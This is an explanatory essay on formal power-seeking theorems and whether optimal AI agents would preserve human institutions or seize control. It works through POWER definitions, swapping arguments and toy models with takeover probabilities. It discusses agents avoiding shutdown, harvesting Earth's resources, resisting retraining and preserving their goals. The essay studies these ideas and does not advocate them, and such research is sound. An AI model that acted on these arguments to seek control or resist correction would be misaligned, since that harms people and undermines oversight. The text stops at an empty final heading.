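# Do power-seeking theorems predict that AI agents preserve institutions or seize control?

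## How the theorems define options and power

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about an agent that makes the best available choice for whatever goal it has. They show that, for most of the goals it might have, the best choices lead towards situations with more options. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best known of these theorems, and later writers usually cite its 2021 version. The theorems attract attention because researchers want to know how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) agents would behave before anyone builds them. Part of that question is whether such agents, in keeping their options open, would leave institutions standing or take them over. Institutions here are the courts, markets, governments and similar arrangements on which many human projects depend.

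Before any of the theorems were proved, Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would share certain means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky illustrated it with a machine that turns the planet, people included, into computing hardware to prove a mathematical conjecture. Sceptics replied that such stories project human drives on to machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the idea follows from the structure of an agent's choices alone, without assuming human-like drives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by Thorstad (2026), surveys the small literature that followed and notes that most of the later theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues.

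The 2021 paper can be read as supporting both answers. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase would strictly reduce what the robot could do afterwards, so their results suggest that optimal behaviour tends to avoid breaking it immediately. By analogy, this seems to be a reason for an agent to leave institutions alone. In their discussion, however, they conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the ...", which points towards seizing control. Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also contains support for both answers. He develops a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete other tasks, and finds that it produces cautious, option-preserving behaviour in simulated worlds. He also predicts that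 most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

Other writers accept neither inference. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires and finds that their choices are biased in some ways, such as towards leaving less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad thinks the theorems do not establish that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. How well the theorems support any of these readings depends on their mathematical definitions of "options" and "power", which are narrower than the ordinary meanings.

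### States, actions and goals

The theorems apply to a simple kind of model called a Markov decision process, which resembles a one-player board game. The model has a finite list of states, each of which completely describes the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen. In each state the agent chooses from some actions, and a fixed rule gives the state that follows each action, or the probabilities of several possible next states. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent reached that state.

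A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. If eating a cherry earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the goal is to eat the cherry. However, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) warn in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that training a system on a reward does not ensure that it will pursue that reward in new situations.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. To compare policies one needs a total, and the total depends on how much later rewards count. The discount rate, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied once more. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on therefore earns

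R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

When γ is 0.5, a reward on the next step counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and becomes more patient as γ approaches 1. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest possible total under a given reward function and discount rate. Some reward functions have several optimal policies.

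Turner and colleagues hold the world fixed and vary the reward function to find what optimal policies for many different goals have in common. Ordinarily, an engineer starts with one reward function and looks for the best policy for it.

The papers' running example is a world with three exits from the starting state. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The other two lead to a left-hand room and a right-hand room, and the agent cannot return to the start from either. Past the entrance, each room has two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state for ever or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and has to step out of the other before returning to it. A state in which the agent can stay for ever is an end state (the papers call it a 1-cycle). The right-hand room therefore has two end states, the left-hand room has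 one, and shutdown is also an end state.

Two different actions may lead to the same state, and a single action may open up many futures, so Turner and colleagues count whole futures instead of actions. For each policy, they record how often it takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted, and they treat policies with the same record as one option. They then keep only the options that would be uniquely best under some reward function. This excludes shuttling forever between the two right-hand end states, since staying in whichever has the higher reward is at least as good.

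### POWER as average success

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues adopt the view that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they turn it into a number. Write V(s, γ) for the highest total that an agent can earn from state s under reward function R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The capitals mark the technical sense. The average runs over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions, which represents the goals the agent might have. V(s, γ) is how well the agent could do for one of those goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The totals grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient, like the total for the steady reward of 1 above, so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings them back to the scale of a single step's reward.

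For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent earns the same reward r on every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. The average of r is one half, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2 at every discount rate.

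An agent in either of the two right-hand end states can have the better of two rewards at every step from the next one onwards. The average of the better of two uniform draws is 2/3, so the agent's POWER is 2/3, again at every discount rate. The left-hand end state falls in between. From there, the agent can visit the other left-hand state only on every second step, even if that state has the higher reward, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, which looks only to the next step, and falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, for a fully patient one.

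With uniform rewards, an agent in permanent shutdown still has a POWER of one half, because a random goal sometimes happens to favor the only future available. One half is therefore the minimum, and only POWER above it reflects choice. The maximum is the average, across random goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the world. A state has that much POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and remain there.

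The formula has no term for other people, property or coercion, so an agent can have a great deal of POWER while alone on a planet, or little while ruling millions if its possible futures are all the same in the model. Seizing a government raises POWER only to the extent that it opens up futures the agent couldn't reach before, and the same is true of protecting one. Thorstad says it is not surprising that artificial agents would seek power in this sense, since it amounts to being well placed to achieve their goals, whatever those are.

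POWER also assumes that an agent always finds the best policy, which leads to some strange results. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have the reader of their paper pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They define a variant for limited agents and illustrate it with a world that has five final outcomes and so many actions that their number has ten billion digits. Two of the outcomes can each be reached by only one action. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets the average reward of a single draw. Once it learns to reach the three easy outcomes, it gets the best of three draws, and an agent with full knowledge gets the best of five. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected rewards are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6. In this variant, an agent can gain power by learning, even if the world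 around it doesn't change.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. The definition sets no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking.

### What the theorems establish

Everything so far depends on the distribution of reward functions. If an analyst is certain that the agent's only reward lies in the shutdown state, shutdown is the state with the most POWER. To avoid relying on such an assumption, Turner and colleagues prove statements about "most reward functions", a phrase with an exact meaning, explained next.

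One theorem shows that, at every discount rate, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. A state has "more options" than another if the futures open from it include a relabelled copy of those open from the other. The running example meets this symmetry condition because the right-hand room contains a copy of what the left-hand room offers, and each room contains a copy of shutdown. A second theorem shows that when two actions lead into separate parts of the world, and one part contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger part is optimal for most reward functions. Going right therefore tends to beat going left, which tends to beat shutdown.

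Another theorem covers agents so patient that only their long-run average reward counts. For most reward functions, such an agent's optimal policy finishes in the larger of two sets of end states, given a similar symmetry. The agent therefore tends not to finish in any one end state chosen in advance. If the model represents shutdown as a single state with no way out, the agent tends to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. In one position, moving left leads to death and a "game over" screen that never changes, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

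The claim that optimal policies tend to seek POWER needs proof, because an action can lead to more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly and the agent is fully patient, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and the other with a probability of 2/3. POWER is an average of how well the agent could do, whereas the chance that an action is optimal depends on how often it beats the alternatives. Actions that lead to more POWER are often more likely to be optimal, but the theorems have to establish this case by case.

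Each comparison also covers only two options. Shutdown has less POWER than each room for most reward functions, but most reward functions may not put all three in the expected order at once, because the majority may consist of different reward functions in each comparison. The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* adds the more general limit that power, or anything else that agents with varied goals would all have reason to seek, does not completely rank the options an agent might face. The theorems yield no prediction for choices between unranked options.

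### The swapping argument behind "most"

Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing versions of a single reward function. They form these versions by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. "Most reward functions favour A over B" means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its versions strictly favour A as strictly favour B. A therefore does at least as well as B in at least half of the versions.

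Turner and Tadepalli give a small example in which Pac-Man has three possible outcomes. He can go left and immediately die to a ghost, or go right and end with either a cherry or an apple. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

| Reward for death | Reward for the cherry | Reward for the apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
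| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two versions and a fruit in four. In any version where death has the highest reward, swapping that reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, so the agent goes right. Two different starting versions never produce the same result, because repeating the swap restores the original. Each version in which death is best can therefore be paired with a different version in which survival is best, so survival is best in at least as many versions as death.

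Exchanging the rewards for death and the cherry shows only that at least as many versions favour survival as favour death. The apple allows a second exchange, which matches each death-favouring version with another that favours survival, hence the ratio of two to one. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general form: with n separate exchanges of this kind, at least n times as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because exchanging the rewards for death and the cherry turns a cherry-favouring version into a death-favouring one, but if the apple is best, survival stays ahead after the exchange.

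The full theorems apply the same exchange to whole branches of a world. When one branch contains a relabelled copy of another, the relabelling serves as the exchange. The argument is so general because it needs no information about which goals are likely. For the same reason, it counts every version of a goal equally, including versions that no designer would write.

### Ten outcomes for institutions

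A small model with invented numbers illustrates what the definitions imply for the question about institutions. An agent must choose one of three branches and cannot go back. It can reach any of 3 end states if it keeps institutions, only 1 if it wrecks them, and any of 6 if it seizes control. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent is fully patient, so only the end state's reward matters. It knows its reward function and chooses accordingly.

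Such an agent heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the ten end states is equally likely to be that one, so the chance of finishing in a branch is the branch's share of the ten. Calculating POWER also requires the average value of the best of n uniform draws. The best draw is below x only if all n draws are, which has probability xⁿ, so its average is n/(n + 1). This gives 1/2 for shutdown, which has one draw, and 2/3 for the right-hand room, which has two.

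| Branch | End states (assumed) | Chance of finishing there | POWER after entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions kept | 3 | 30% | 3/4 (0.75) |
| Institutions wrecked | 1 | 10% | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Control seized | 6 | 60% | 6/7 (about 0.86) |

In this model, agents tend to avoid wrecking institutions but also tend to seize control. An agent that can only keep institutions or wreck them keeps them with a probability of 3/4. An agent that can only keep them or seize control seizes control with a probability of 2/3. Both results follow from the swapping argument. If a goal favours wreckage over keeping, swapping the reward of the wrecked end state with that of any "kept" end state produces a goal that favours keeping. If a goal favours keeping over control, swapping the rewards of the three "kept" end states with those of three of the six end states under control produces a goal that favours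 control. When all three options are available, nine agents in ten avoid wrecking institutions, but six of those nine seize control.

The agent is twice as likely to finish under seized control as with institutions kept, but the gap in POWER between those branches is only 3/28, or about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average goal does only moderately better under seized control, even though that branch has twice as many end states. The share of goals that favour an action is therefore a poor guide to how much those goals gain from it. The model also leaves out any downside of seizing control, which would reduce the gain.

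The result depends on the 3 and the 6. These are assumptions about how many distinct, lasting outcomes each kind of world contains, and they don't follow from any theorem. If the two numbers were swapped, the agent would have a 60% probability of keeping institutions and a 30% probability of seizing control. If the 6 and the 1 stayed the same but a society with working courts and markets could settle into twelve lasting outcomes instead of three, the agent would keep institutions in about 63% of cases, seize control in about 32% and wreck institutions in about 5%.

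## The case that agents would seize control

Most agents in the ten-outcome example seize control because the model assigns six end states to control and only three to institutions. To forecast takeover, we need some reason to think that control would also make more outcomes reachable in the real world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) made one of the earliest formal attempts to supply one. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they tried to support mathematically Omohundro's claim that agents with almost any goal would gather resources.

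### Regions, resources and the "cheap lunch"

Their model divides the universe into regions. Each region is in some state, and at every step the agent takes an action in each region. The agent has a pool of resources, which it can assign to regions or leave unused. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and each action may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, since owning a machine makes new actions possible.

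The agent's reward function (called a utility function in the paper) scores only the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent chooses whichever feasible plan has the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state in that region the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some step adds new ones. One example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to build them.

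The central theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that the region contributes the same score whatever happens there. Let u be the highest score the agent can reach in all the other regions without using resources from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply the resources for a plan that scores more than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from this region. This follows because a plan that extracts nothing can score at most u elsewhere, so the plan with the cheap lunch has a higher total score.

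Another theorem covers agents that do care about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the best and worst scores the region could receive. Every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region if they would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than Δ. Suppose an agent can score 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them, a gain of 4. If Δ is 3, every optimal plan extracts something, but if Δ is 5, the theorem doesn't apply and the best plan depends on how much extraction lowers the region's score.

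Both theorems guarantee only that the agent extracts something from the region, not that it takes everything. For the stronger result, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

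Suppose one region, h, has a weight of zero and the other regions start with at least m 0s between them. Every optimal plan then burns all the cells in h, or all but one. If a plan left two cells in h unburnt while a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning one and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. (The proof also covers the case in which no 0 remains elsewhere.) The agent may still burn cells in h if h has a positive weight. If two 0s remained in h, the agent would gain by burning one and turning the other into a 1, so at most one 0 survives.

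### What the model implies about people and trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suppose that people live in region h. They argue that an agent can harvest the Earth as well as the rest of the universe, in reply to critics who had said that powerful machines would ignore humanity because resources are so abundant elsewhere. The agent would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they find implausible. By their figures, a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold roughly another hundred million joules.

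Other critics had pointed out that trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree, as long as trade is the easiest way to get what people have, but they predict that an agent would switch to force once it could gain more that way. This prediction comes from their discussion, not their theorems. The model treats other agents only as parts of a region whose reactions the agent can already predict, so nobody there plans ahead or bargains. The theorems also don't distinguish between buying and taking. An agent that only bought useful goods in that region would satisfy their conclusion, because buying also brings in new resources.

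The same reasoning applies to institutions. If a tax office brings in more while running than its staff and buildings would bring in elsewhere, an indifferent agent does best to keep it running and take the revenue. The model therefore gives an agent a reason to destroy an institution only when its parts would yield more elsewhere, so it supports a forecast of takeover more readily than one of destruction.

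### Does the model assume its conclusion?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorem about indifferent agents adds little, because everyone already knew that an agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well. A forecast of takeover has to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that do care about people. For these, he thinks, the model shows only that they would sometimes move resources from one place to another, as most decision-makers can and should, not that they would take enough to disempower humanity permanently.

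He also notes that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give the human region a large weight. The agent would then prefer to move resources towards people. Among other remedies, he suggests having the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act whose probability falls below a threshold.

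Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. They were addressing people who did not find it obvious, including those who expected an indifferent machine to leave humanity alone. The theorem is useful against these skeptics because it means they would have to show that extracting resources uses up more than it yields.

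A better reply to Thorstad starts from the theorem that doesn't assume indifference. Whether an agent's concern for a region protects that region depends on how much the agent could gain elsewhere from the region's resources. That gain may grow as the agent becomes more capable, while Δ stays at the value the designers set, so concern that restrains a weak agent may not restrain a strong one. Thorstad suggests bounding the reward function, which would limit the gain, but the designers would still have to make Δ large enough to outweigh it.

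A large weight may not protect people either. In the Bit Universe, a heavily weighted region ends up with hardly any 0s, whether or not its inhabitants liked them. People are safe only if the agent's scores for their region roughly match their own, and a larger weight makes a mismatch worse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a mismatch because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad is right that their theorems don't support this premise. If it is true, the model gives a serious reason to expect a takeover. If not, the model describes a kind of agent that nobody has to build, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest avoiding it by not building powerful maximisers or by giving them a goal with the right incentives towards people.

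### The 2021 conjecture about resources

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require the agent to be indifferent to anyone, but they concern options and contain no measure of resources. In the region model, resources and options go together by construction, because an agent can always leave extra resources unused and so never loses a choice by having them. The 2021 model has only states and the moves between them, so hoarding is favoured only if the analyst specifies a world in which states with more resources lead to more possible futures.

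Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but only in their paper's discussion section. They introduce the conjecture with the words "Extrapolating from our results", just after warning that fully patient agents would generally stop designers from deactivating them.

Proving the conjecture would require showing that an agent with more resources can reach a copy of every future open to an agent with fewer, which is plausible for money or energy. It would also require showing that the agent's gain is other agents' loss. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says there is not yet a formal understanding of "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. It cites earlier work on games between a program and a person, in which programs that minimised the person's influence behaved as adversaries and programs that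 maximised it were helpful. That work is evidence that disempowerment harms people, but not that POWER-seeking leads to disempowerment.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) derives an incentive specifically to resist human control, and does so without averaging over goals. The result applies only to agents that see no corrective value in being overridden and whose goals don't themselves require human welfare. Clark calls it "nearly analytic" once these conditions are attached.

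### Power as a set of lotteries

Christian Tarsney gives a more general argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He thinks the earlier theorems assume too much about how the world is laid out and how an agent adds up its rewards, so his model uses neither regions nor step-by-step rewards. Instead, an agent faces a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses a branch, at others each branch has a fixed probability, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the plan with the highest expected number.

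On this approach, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by treating its reward function as random, under three conditions: every way of reassigning the same rewards among the outcomes is equally likely, no range of possible reward functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly does not value all outcomes equally. Unlike the ten-outcome example, his model does not assume that each reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

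He calls a goal convergent if such a random agent tends to choose whatever gives it more of that goal. Convergence too comes in three strengths, depending on whether the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the alternative, strictly more likely to, or certain to. The tendency must hold under every distribution that meets his conditions. He then tests four definitions of "more power".

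| One position gives more power than another if its lotteries… | A random agent choosing between the two… |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and some besides | is strictly more likely to choose it |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | chooses it with probability 1 |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's, and some besides | is at least as likely to choose it |
| extend beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | is strictly more likely to choose it |

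In the second row, the agent can always improve on the best lottery available to it from the weaker position by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might come close to this because they help with almost any goal, but he admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

The third row is closest to the symmetry condition of the 2021 theorems. Its guarantee is weak because an extra option may not make an action more likely to be chosen. Suppose one action gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second action lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the labels A and B are swapped, the first action matches the first lottery, so the second action offers a copy of the first action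 plus an extra option. But C always has a probability of 1/6, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers A or B. An agent that prefers A takes the first action and one that prefers B takes the second, so the two actions are equally likely. The ten-outcome example also falls in this row. Tarsney's result shows only that seizing control is at least as likely as keeping institutions in that example, and the probability of 2/3 comes from counting the end states.

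With some idealisation, staying in operation gives an agent more power by the first definition. Once destroyed, it can bring about only one lottery, and if it survives, it can presumably obtain much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also never removes a lottery from the agent's options, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary, but they imply that an agent certain to prefer a more powerful position would also accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it. He also considers agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. If an agent might be like this, we can no longer be certain what it would choose. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so he thinks the overall tendency to seek power might well survive.

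### Why power leaves some options unranked

All four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair and still predict what random agents choose by comparing two kinds of limited power. With ten possible outcomes, an agent with the first kind can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. An agent with the second kind can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

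An easily pleased agent, which gives nine outcomes a reward of 1 and the tenth 0, expects 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. It prefers the first, where it can rule out the one bad outcome. A hard-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a reward of 1 and the rest 0, expects 1/9 from the first position and 1/4 from the second. It prefers the second, where it can make its favourite outcome more likely. Tarsney's conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either type, so we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing which type is common.

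Choices about institutions can easily take this form. An agent might have to choose between a legal order that protects it from the worst outcomes and a high office that would let it promote one favoured project. Assuming that the agent seeks power in general isn't enough to predict which it would choose.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can avoid the worst outcome and secure the best, so both types above would expect a reward of 1. Under every reward function, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power does not arise.

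Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but an agent's expected reward changes only gradually as the available probabilities change, so a position from which it could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that his results are most informative about agents with a good chance of such power. These agents would be tempted to seek it unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. He thinks convergence may reveal little about what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where no one can come close to absolute power and pursuing it rules out things like a quiet private life.

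This is the best version of the case for seizure, because it doesn't assume that the agent is indifferent to people or that control has more end states. It does assume ignorance about the agent's goals, and Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He adds that the worry about catastrophe hardly depends on exact probabilities, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be alarming enough.

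An agent can also have power over outcomes without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings anyone proposed, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one can secure an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. An agent that seeks power among such rivals will therefore, at least to some extent, seek to disempower them. Tarsney finds this plausible but leaves the formal question open, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their conjecture.

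### Institutions that the agent could rebuild

The first definition in the table suggests an argument for takeover that doesn't require counting end states. Suppose an agent that seized control could still run the courts and markets exactly as before, or rebuild them if they had collapsed. It could then bring about everything that was possible with institutions left alone, plus whatever control adds. Taking over a court, unlike wrecking it, would close off no options, so wanting to keep its options open would give the agent no reason to leave institutions independent.

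In the ten-outcome example, this means an agent that seizes control can still reach all ten end states, including the three with institutions and the one with wreckage. Its POWER is then 10/11, or about 0.91, against 0.75 if it keeps institutions. It strictly prefers seizing control with a probability of 70% and is indifferent with a probability of 30%, so it never strictly prefers to keep institutions. An indifferent agent would keep them if seizing control had any drawback, such as a chance of failure.

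The argument fails for things that no agent can rebuild. An agent in control of a court could reproduce its rulings, but it could not restore an unbroken record of independence. Elections that a ruler could annul at any time are not free, even if the ruler never interferes. The trust of people who have lived through a seizure may not return either. These outcomes depend on their history, and seizing control permanently rules them out. Tarsney concedes the general point, saying that absolute power is arguably impossible if one distinguishes outcomes finely enough.

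The size of this effect depends on how many outcomes require unbroken independence. If one of the three end states with institutions does, the agent can reach nine end states after seizing control, and its POWER there falls slightly, to 0.90. It still strictly prefers control with a probability of 70%, but now strictly prefers to keep institutions with a probability of 10%. If all three require independence, the probabilities are 70% and 30%. In both cases, the agents that now prefer to keep institutions would otherwise have been indifferent, so the share that favours control does not fall.

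Even near-absolute power would not satisfy the opposed agents, because seizing control makes the outcome they want most impossible. They would lose little if each outcome only became slightly less likely. They are a minority only because the example has so few outcomes that seizing control rules out. In the variant with twelve lasting outcomes under institutions, they would be the majority if an agent that seized control could recreate none of the twelve.

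## The case that agents would avoid irreversible disruption

Some agents in the last section kept institutions because seizing control would have ruled out the outcome they wanted most. Turner and colleagues' remark about the vase relies on a similar idea, since a robot that walks past the vase can still break it later. The remark covers only breaking the vase immediately, and it depends on how the world is laid out. A robot rewarded only for shards would still break the vase at once.

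### From vases to courts, markets and supply chains

An action is irreversible if the agent can no longer reach some earlier state after taking it. Breaking a vase is irreversible, and bankrupting the only firm that makes a certain component might be too, if its staff scatter and nobody else knows the process. Working courts let an agent enforce contracts or contest fines, and markets let it buy things it can't make. An agent that leaves these institutions alone can use them, ignore them or wreck them later, but once it has wrecked them, it can reach only futures without them. The agent in the ten-outcome example faces this same choice between keeping and wrecking institutions.

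Turner and colleagues do not draw this inference, and it is weaker than the original argument about the vase. Unlike a vase, a court can freeze an agent's accounts or order its shutdown, and a competitor can outbid it. Institutions close some of an agent's options and open others, so the argument holds only if they leave the agent with more options overall. Many institutions also recover from damage, as markets do after crashes and courts do after wars, and the vase argument gives an agent much less reason to avoid temporary damage.

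### Gallow's random agent

Gallow asks more generally what a rational agent would tend to do if we knew nothing about its desires. His model starts from a collection of "worlds", each a complete way that things might go. It represents the agent's desires as a function D that gives each world W a number D(W), which is higher the better the world satisfies the agent. The model has no step-by-step rewards. In the forum discussion of *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, an earlier version of the paper, he explains that a world includes all of history. An agent's desires can therefore be well satisfied in a world where the agent dies early or never exists.

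If act A would lead to world W with probability P_A(W), the agent's expected score for A is

Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

with the sum running over all worlds. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected score.

Gallow represents ignorance about the agent's desires by sampling them randomly, under three conditions. Every world has the same average score, μ. Each world's score is equally likely to be a given amount above or below μ. Knowing the scores of some worlds doesn't help predict the scores of the others.

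Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's own choices, so two different acts can't lead to the same world. Seizing control and running the courts exactly as before therefore produces a different world from never seizing control. Every act is then uniquely best under infinitely many possible desires. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might dislike being interrupted, even by a takeover that would later give it more computers. This is one reason Gallow's results are weaker than those in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where a random agent sometimes chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. That result requires the same outcomes to be available from both positions.

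### Single choices and the bias against chance

Gallow proves that a random agent facing a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. For any desires that favour seizing control over keeping institutions, reflecting every score about μ, so that a world at μ + 3 moves to μ − 3, reverses the preference. Under Gallow's conditions, the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals.

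So no act in a single decision can have a probability above 1/2 of being the best, because it would have to beat each of its rivals. Gallow also proves that when n acts are available, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Seizing control had a probability of 60% in the ten-outcome example because it led to a further choice among six end states, which made it the first step of several possible plans.

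Within these limits, a random agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that every world's score follows the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with standard deviation σ. Across the agent's possible desires, the expected score of act A then has a standard deviation of σ‖P_A‖, where

‖P_A‖ = √( Σ P_A(W)² )

This quantity is 1 if the act leads to one world for certain, and 1/2 if it is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. The expected score of an uncertain act averages over worlds the agent likes and dislikes, so it is usually middling. A predictable act is more often either the best option or the worst.

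Suppose an agent can keep institutions, wreck them or seize control, and treats each as a single act. If seizing control leads to one known world and each of the other acts leads to one of four equally likely worlds, the agent seizes control with a probability of about 40% and takes each of the other acts with a probability of about 30%. If keeping institutions is the predictable act instead, the agent keeps them with a probability of about 40%.

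The bias towards predictable outcomes can favour either preserving institutions or seizing control. Nobody can say in detail what would follow the collapse of a payments system, which counts against wrecking one. But a ruler has less need to guess what courts and voters will do, which seems to count in favour of control. One reader of the draft suggested that the bias would favour eliminating other agents for this reason. Gallow replied that the attempt must also be predictable. A plan for eliminating people may depend at every stage on how they respond, so even a foolproof plan could lead to many different histories. He also doubts that a future without humanity would be more predictable.

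Another reply in the discussion was that people often behave predictably. This weakens Gallow's point about the attempt, but it also means an agent would gain less predictability by removing people. In any case, the effect is modest. Gallow notes that someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

### Preserving desires

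Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep the desires they have. In his example, an agent will eventually choose between outcomes a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever outcome it now prefers. If it changes them, it will end up with a and changed desires. It therefore changes them only if it now prefers that result to both a and b with its desires unchanged. If the scores it now gives these three results come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with a probability of 2/3.

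This bias favours resisting institutions that could retrain the agent, such as a regulator or developer, because retraining could change its present desires. Gallow accepts that this might give the agent a reason to act against people. He adds that people may help to satisfy its desires in other ways, and that nothing shows this bias would outweigh the others in a realistic decision.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to pursue a goal it still has. This objection has less force against Gallow's example than against the general claim that any rational agent would guard its goals, because Gallow's agent decides whether to change while it still has its old desires, and ranks the results by them.

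### Keeping later choices open

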